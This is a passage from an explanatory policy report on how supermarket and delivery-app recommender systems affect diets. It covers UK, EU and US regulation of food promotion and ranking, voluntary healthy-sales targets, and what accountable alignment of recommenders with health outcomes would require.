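The grocer earns more with the old ranking whatever its rival does. A law that made both grocers change their rankings would cut the loss from £10 million to £5 million. The remaining loss would come from both selling fewer snacks. The two grocers therefore have no commercial reason to agree to change, and an agreement between competitors about what to promote might break competition law anyway.

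Britain's planned standard for healthy food sales should create "a level playing field, so there isn't a first mover disadvantage", according to the UK government's *Healthy food revolution to tackle obesity epidemic*. In the example, the level playing field is worth £5 million to a grocer that wants to change, but the grocer still has to cover the other £5 million.

This may help explain which rules supermarkets ask for. The Grocer reports that Tesco's chief executive, Ken Murphy, called for mandatory reporting of healthier food sales, and that Sainsbury's, Asda, Morrisons, Aldi and Lidl quickly backed the idea. Mandatory reporting would require little more of Tesco, which already publishes its figures. The government's plan added targets and fines.

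The loss might be smaller than in the example, because healthy food is often more expensive. ATNi found that healthier baskets cost 10% to 60% more than less healthy ones at every retailer it compared. A shop could therefore make up some of its lost snack sales, but its customers would pay more for their food.

### What companies can do without a law

A sales-weighted target commits a retailer to making healthy products a set share of its sales, so stocking a healthy product doesn't help meet the target unless people buy it. In 2021 Tesco promised that healthier products would make up 65% of its sales by 2025, up from about 58%, and it had passed 60% by 2024. Sainsbury's chose a target of 85%, but it counts products that are "better for you" as well as healthy ones, so the two percentages can't show which retailer sells healthier food.

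Many large retailers have no such target. ATNi found no public sales-weighted targets at E.Leclerc or Intermarché in France, and no clear nutrition targets with deadlines at the three largest South African grocers. Carrefour did better, setting targets for changing recipes and linking loyalty rewards to nutrition. Walmart, Kroger and Food Lion treat nutrition as a material business risk, but each uses its own scoring system.

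Retailers can also meet a target without improving anyone's diet, a risk that the Food Foundation's *Healthy food sales reporting* calls gaming. Suppose a shop sells 100 tonnes of food and drink, of which 60 tonnes are healthy. If it promotes bottled water and sells 15 tonnes more, its healthy share rises from 60% to 65% (75 of 115 tonnes), even though it sells as many crisps as before. A retailer should therefore also publish its total sales of less healthy products, in tonnes and calories.

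Supplier agreements change what brands pay to promote. In the earlier example, the shop made 7 cents per viewer from the sponsored biscuit and 5 cents from the oats. If the shop keeps 80% of advertising income, the oats supplier would have to pay 2.5 cents per viewer to match the biscuit. The shop could instead persuade the biscuit maker to spend the same budget on a range with less sugar. That agreement has a good chance of lasting because it protects the shop's income, but it favours large manufacturers with money and a reformulated product over most apple growers, who have neither. No published trial appears to have measured how such agreements affect everything shoppers buy.

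Better data from suppliers would make these agreements easier to write. According to West's *Leading manufacturers commit to reporting on healthy food sales* (2026), five large manufacturers have promised to report their sales of healthy food in Britain from 2027. Bhowmik's *Danone, Intersnack to report on "healthy food" sales in UK* (2026) also names the brewer Carlsberg.

Tying executive pay to a health target can give executives a reason to defend the target when it conflicts with quarterly sales. Ahold Delhaize, the Dutch-Belgian group that owns Food Lion, has tied part of its executives' bonuses to the share of own-brand sales that comes from healthy products. Food Lion had the largest share of healthier own-brand products among the three American retailers that ATNi assessed, at 45%, but three companies are too few to show that pay was the reason.

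The health bonus also has to be large enough to outweigh any loss in the profit bonus. Suppose an executive can earn £1 million, of which 70% depends on profit and 10% on healthy sales. If a healthier ranking earns the whole health bonus but cuts the profit bonus by a fifth, the executive gains £100,000 but loses £140,000.

Investors can also push for targets. Tesco set its 65% target after the campaign group ShareAction organised a shareholder resolution on healthy sales. But in 2024 Nestlé's shareholders rejected a ShareAction resolution by a large majority. The Food Foundation's *Investors call for urgent introduction of mandatory health reporting* describes a statement by 23 investors who manage $1.33 trillion and want Britain to make reporting and targets compulsory. Food companies are presumably a small part of that sum. Investors who own shares in several competing grocers have a good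 reason to prefer a rule for all of them, since they gain nothing when one takes customers from another.

User controls, such as a setting for fewer snacks, are the cheapest voluntary measure for companies and probably the weakest. The grocery delivery experiment suggests that the people who most need such tools are less likely to use them. A company can also advertise such a setting even if hardly anyone finds it.

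Britain's experience with sugar is fairly strong evidence against relying on companies' goodwill. The government asked food companies to cut the sugar in everyday products by 20% between 2015 and 2020, and they cut it by about 3.5%. Over the same period, the sugar in soft drinks covered by a new tax fell by about 46%. The comparison overstates the tax's advantage, because replacing sugar with sweetener is much easier in lemonade than in cake. The Food Foundation (2026) notes that businesses increasingly accept that voluntary approaches have fallen short.

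### What British law covers

The first two rules in the table come from the Food (Promotion and Placement) (England) Regulations 2021. A product is "less healthy" if it belongs to a listed category, such as crisps or breakfast cereal, and fails the Ofcom model.

| Rule | Scope | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Online placement, England | Businesses with 50 or more employees may not offer less healthy packaged food on the home page, at the checkout, in pop-ups, or while a shopper is browsing or searching for other kinds of food | In force since October 2022 |
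| Volume promotions, England | The same businesses may not use offers such as "buy one get one free" or "50% extra free" on these products, in shops or online. Ordinary price cuts remain legal | In force since October 2025 |
| Paid online advertising, whole UK | Businesses with 250 or more employees may not pay for online advertisements for identifiable less healthy products, at any time of day | In force since January 2026 |
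| Healthy-sales reporting, UK plan | Large food businesses would have to report how healthy their sales are | Not yet law |

The placement rules come closest to regulating a recommender. A checkout prompt can't suggest chocolate, and a search for bread can't bring up cakes. But a page of favourites can include any less healthy product the customer has bought before, so the saved lists that reinforce old habits remain legal. A search for biscuits can also list the most sugary ones first. Most takeaway meals are not packaged in advance, so the rules don't affect how a delivery app ranks burgers and salads.

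Some evidence suggests that the placement rules work in physical shops. Researchers at the University of Leeds estimated that supermarkets sold about two million fewer of the restricted products a day, or roughly one fewer in every hundred items sold. Food prices were rising very fast at the time, which makes it harder to isolate the effect, and the result provides little evidence about whether the rules work on home pages. The fixed penalty for a breach is £2,500, which is very little for a national supermarket.

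The advertising ban covers paid promotion but not how algorithms rank products. A chocolate maker cannot pay a social network or an influencer to promote a particular bar. From its wording, the law also seems to prohibit paying for a sponsored place for the bar on a supermarket's website. However, the maker can advertise its brand without showing the bar, and can post about the bar on its own page. The supermarket's algorithm can also recommend the bar if nobody has paid for the recommendation.

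The Center for Digital Democracy's *Regulating the Digital Obesogenic Ecosystem* describes the online advertising ban as part of a strategy to "future-proof" policy on childhood obesity. The government estimated that the ban and the matching limits on television would remove up to 7.2 billion calories a year from children's diets, or up to 1.4 calories a day for each of about 14 million children. Children who see many advertisements might benefit much more than the average, but the ban alone is unlikely to transform diets.

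The rules still use the 2004–05 version of the Ofcom model, although the government published an updated one in January 2026. The Obesity Health Alliance's *The 2018 Nutrient Profiling Model* (2026) looked at end-of-aisle displays in one Tesco superstore and estimated that 45 of the 68 products in scope passed the old model but would fail the new one. One store is a very small sample, but the result shows how much can depend on the choice of formula. Kellogg's challenged the formula in the High Court in 2022, arguing that it should score cereals together with the milk people add, but lost.

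The reporting plan dates from July 2025 and has moved slowly. According to Ingredients Network's *Can the UK's new healthy food rules work?* (2025), the government intends to make reporting mandatory by 2029 and to set targets for companies after the next election. It had planned to consult on the details in spring 2026. According to the Obesity Health Alliance's *Health Experts Warn Government is Running Out of Time* (2026), the government had not published the consultation by 12 November 2026, when 68 health organisations and experts wrote to complain about the delay.

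It is also unclear who would enforce the standard. According to *Healthier Food Targets and Reporting (HFTR)* (Chaudhary, Cooper and Holmes, 2026), a minister has named the Food Standards Agency as a potential regulator, subject to consultation. Devlin writes in *Supermarkets could face fines for failing healthy eating targets in obesity crackdown* that fines would be a last resort for companies that refuse to cooperate.

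A target for sales would suit recommenders better than a list of forbidden pages, because the retailer could choose whatever ranking, prices and recipes met it most cheaply. In its health plan, the government suggests repealing the placement and volume-promotion rules once the standard is in place. If it did so before the targets took effect, companies would have to report their sales but would be freer than they are now to promote crisps.

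### What EU law requires of recommenders

The EU's Digital Services Act regulates recommenders directly, but it contains no nutritional standard. It applies to online platforms, which include marketplaces with outside sellers and delivery apps that list restaurants, but not supermarkets that sell only their own stock. All but the smallest platforms must state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, explain why these matter more than others, and describe any options users have for changing them.

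Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties:

- They must offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to predict someone's tastes or behaviour.
- They must assess systemic risks every year, including risks to public health, and consider how their recommenders and advertising systems contribute.
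- They must reduce the risks they find, pay for independent audits, and give approved researchers access to data.

The European Commission can fine very large online platforms up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for breaking the Digital Services Act. The shopping services it first placed in this group included Amazon, AliExpress and Zalando. It later added Shein and Temu, but no supermarket or food-delivery app.

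These duties would give a reviewer limited help. A platform could state its main parameters as "your past orders, popularity and delivery time" without giving their weights. A page without profiling might just list bestselling foods, which are often unhealthy.

The systemic risk duty has more potential because it could require a platform that sells a lot of food to examine whether its ranking worsens diets, if the Commission reads "public health" that broadly. Nobody appears to have tested this reading. Amazon argued that marketplaces do not create systemic risks and should not be in the group of platforms with this duty, but the EU's General Court rejected its case in November 2025.

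In its proceedings against Temu, and against Shein since February 2026, the Commission is examining whether the companies properly disclose the main parameters of their recommender systems and offer an option without profiling. It is also examining addictive features, such as the games and rewards described earlier. Temu's fine was for illegal products, so it set no precedent on either issue. Even a complete victory for the Commission would only clarify the rules on transparency and addictive design, without settling which products a shop may recommend.

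The Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU law, could apply to supermarkets' own websites because it would update consumer law, which covers any trader. The Commission has consulted on manipulative and addictive design, influencer marketing and unfair personalisation, and scheduled its proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so companies are unlikely to face new duties for a couple of years.

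In its letter of 13 November 2026, *Protecting Europe's children from unhealthy food marketing*, the EU Food Policy Coalition asks the Commission for enforceable rules on unhealthy food marketing to children across all media, because protection currently depends on where a child lives.

### American powers, and what the FTC is investigating

American regulators could do a fair amount under existing law, though none has a clear mandate to make companies rank healthier products higher. The FTC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026) sets out the agency's two main tests. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that affects their decision. It is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

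An app that filled its "healthy" row with petrol-station shops, as one did in Australia, would be a good candidate for a deception case. It would be much harder to prove that putting crisps first is unfair, because the company would reply that shoppers can scroll down. Congress has also barred the FTC since 1980 from using unfairness as the basis for rules against children's advertising.

On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) opened an inquiry into personalised pricing. It sent orders to Uber, DoorDash, Instacart, Walmart, Target, Lyft and three airlines, which have 45 days to respond. According to *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (Smalley, 2026), the inquiry covers the prices customers see and the pay of gig workers. The FTC's public description does not extend it to ranking. All seven examples in the proposed policy statement, from August, also concern price.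 In one, a grocer charges more for milk because several children live in the customer's home.

This leaves a gap even for someone who cares only about what customers spend, because an app can get a customer to pay more without changing any price, by listing a $6 loaf above a $3 one. FTC staff had considered this in an earlier study. Its preliminary findings, published in January 2025, included a hypothetical shop that shows new parents expensive baby thermometers first. The agency's current chair, Andrew Ferguson, later closed that study. The companies' answers to the new orders may still reveal something about ranking, since companies can use the same predictions about a customer to set prices and to rank products.

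The inquiry uses the FTC's power to demand information for a study without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Greenthal and colleagues point out that the FTC relied on this power for its reports on food marketing to children. The FTC could use the same power to ask delivery apps for their score formulas and A/B test results, which would probably be the most useful single step an American regulator could take.

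The Department of Agriculture has narrower powers, but it decides which shops may accept SNAP, the benefit that helps people on low incomes buy food. About 84% of American food retailers accept it, so Greenthal and colleagues suggest making healthier marketing and placement a condition of accepting SNAP. They also raise a serious concern that a retailer could stop taking SNAP payments online, leaving poor customers with less choice.

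The Food and Drug Administration requires large restaurant chains to show calories, but its 2023 draft guidance treated this as voluntary on delivery apps. A 2022 study that Greenthal and colleagues cite found at least one calorie figure on 58% of DoorDash menus, 51% of Uber Eats menus and 12% of Grubhub menus.

Cities and states can also act. The California cities of Berkeley and Perris allow only healthier food and drink at the checkouts of large shops. Greenthal and colleagues recommend that future laws of this kind specify how they apply to online checkouts.

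### Food advertising as an "algorithmic determinant of health"

Most of these laws deal with one advertisement, price or page at a time. In *The right to a healthy online environment* (*Internet Policy Review*, 2026), Parker, Stirling and Johnson argue that governments should regulate the whole flow of food marketing. They use the term "algorithmic determinant of health" for the way platforms create advertising environments that promote unhealthy diets.

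The phrase builds on an established idea, which WHO's *Commercial determinants of health* defines as the conditions, actions and omissions of companies that affect health, for better or worse. Northcott and colleagues had already described social media use as a digital determinant, because it exposes people to targeted marketing for alcohol, gambling and unhealthy food. On this view, a platform bears some responsibility when a teenager sees a hundred burger advertisements in a week, even if each one is legal.

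Parker and colleagues argue that human rights oblige both governments and platforms to protect people from these flows. They reviewed the food-marketing policies of twelve major ad-funded platforms and concluded that the platforms do not meet these obligations. They consider Britain's Online Safety Act too narrow to help, and see more promise in a digital duty of care, which they find in the Digital Services Act.

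The review covers platforms' policies, which may differ from the advertising people see. A platform might not enforce a strict policy, or might show little food advertising despite a weak one. The human rights argument also depends on government action, since the United Nations' principles on business and human rights do not bind companies by themselves.

Parker and colleagues are concerned with advertising, so their argument applies quite well to the sponsored places a supermarket sells, but less well to its unpaid recommendations. A duty of care could require a food app company to measure how much unhealthy food it shows to different groups, take reasonable steps if the result is bad, and give a regulator the evidence. It would not necessarily dictate the order of items on the page.

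A duty of care can preserve adults' freedom to choose what they eat by leaving every product on sale and letting people opt out of a healthier ranking. Objections based on freedom of choice are much weaker for children, who are the subject of most food-marketing rules.

Proving causation is a bigger problem. *US Children Bombarded By Online Junk Food Marketing* (Thompson, 2026) reports that American children and teenagers see nearly 4,000 online junk-food marketing messages a year, and that 92% promote unhealthy options. These figures measure exposure, not its effect on weight. Better evidence comes from London, where the transport network banned junk-food advertisements in 2019. Yau and colleagues (2022) estimated that households then bought about 1,000 fewer calories a week from less healthy products than they otherwise would have. But that study concerns posters, and no study has cleanly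 isolated the effect of a commercial ranking algorithm on people's diets.

A duty of care requires companies to respond reasonably to foreseeable risks, even without proof that a ranking made a particular person ill. When evidence is lacking, testing the ranking would be a reasonable response. The lack of evidence is also a good reason not to start with heavy penalties for the contents of a page.

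If every company had the same duties, small companies would spend a larger share of their sales on compliance. An audit that costs £500,000 a year is 0.005% of sales for a supermarket with £10 billion in food sales, and 2.5% for an app with £20 million in sales. A sensible law would exempt small businesses or give them a simpler test, as the British rules and the Digital Services Act do in different ways.

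Objections based on commercial speech arise mainly in the United States. Under the First Amendment, the government may restrict truthful advertising only if the restriction directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary. Courts are more tolerant of rules that require factual disclosures, though in 2019 a federal appeals court blocked San Francisco's requirement that advertisements for sugary drinks carry a health warning.

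It is less clear whether the order of yoghurts on a page counts as speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some social media feeds as protected expression but did not decide whether that protection covers feeds that only follow users' behaviour. To claim protection, a company would have to argue that its ranking expresses its own views, which would be hard to reconcile with the claim that it only gives customers what they want. American lawmakers would probably be on safer legal ground requiring audits and disclosure than prescribing an order.

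### What alignment with health outcomes would require

A company that says its recommender supports health should be able to meet six requirements, and no current law imposes all of them.

| Requirement | What the company should show | Where current rules fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A stated objective | A score formula or guardrail that includes health, with its weight or minimum | The Digital Services Act requires the main parameters but not the weights |
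| An agreed measure | Results on a public body's health score, for what people buy and what the page shows | British rules use an old formula, and American retailers use their own |
| A named person responsible | An executive who can stop a launch that crosses the health guardrail | The largest EU platforms need a compliance officer, but not one for diet |
| Outside access to data | Logs of pages, positions, payments and purchases, with customers' identities protected | EU researchers can request data only from the largest platforms |
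| Tests on outcomes | Randomised tests of whole baskets over several months, published whatever the result | No rule described here requires them |
| A consequence for missing the target | A penalty, or a lost bonus, larger than the gain from missing it | England's fixed penalty is £2,500, and the UK targets do not exist yet |

The agreed measure should account for position. *Food policy is still regulating streets*, a researcher's summary of a letter to *The Lancet*, calls for measures weighted by what people view and for audits of the food marketing that algorithms show to adolescents.

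Outside researchers, as well as the company's engineers, should be able to run the tests. If an outside researcher can choose the question, see the unsuccessful versions and publish the answer, it is much harder for the company to pick a flattering result.

The consequence matters most when the other five requirements reveal a failure. If missing the target saves a retailer £5 million a year and the regulator catches half of all failures, the penalty has to exceed £10 million for compliance to be cheaper. The regulator should judge results over two or three years, because a heatwave can raise ice cream sales enough to distort one summer's figures.
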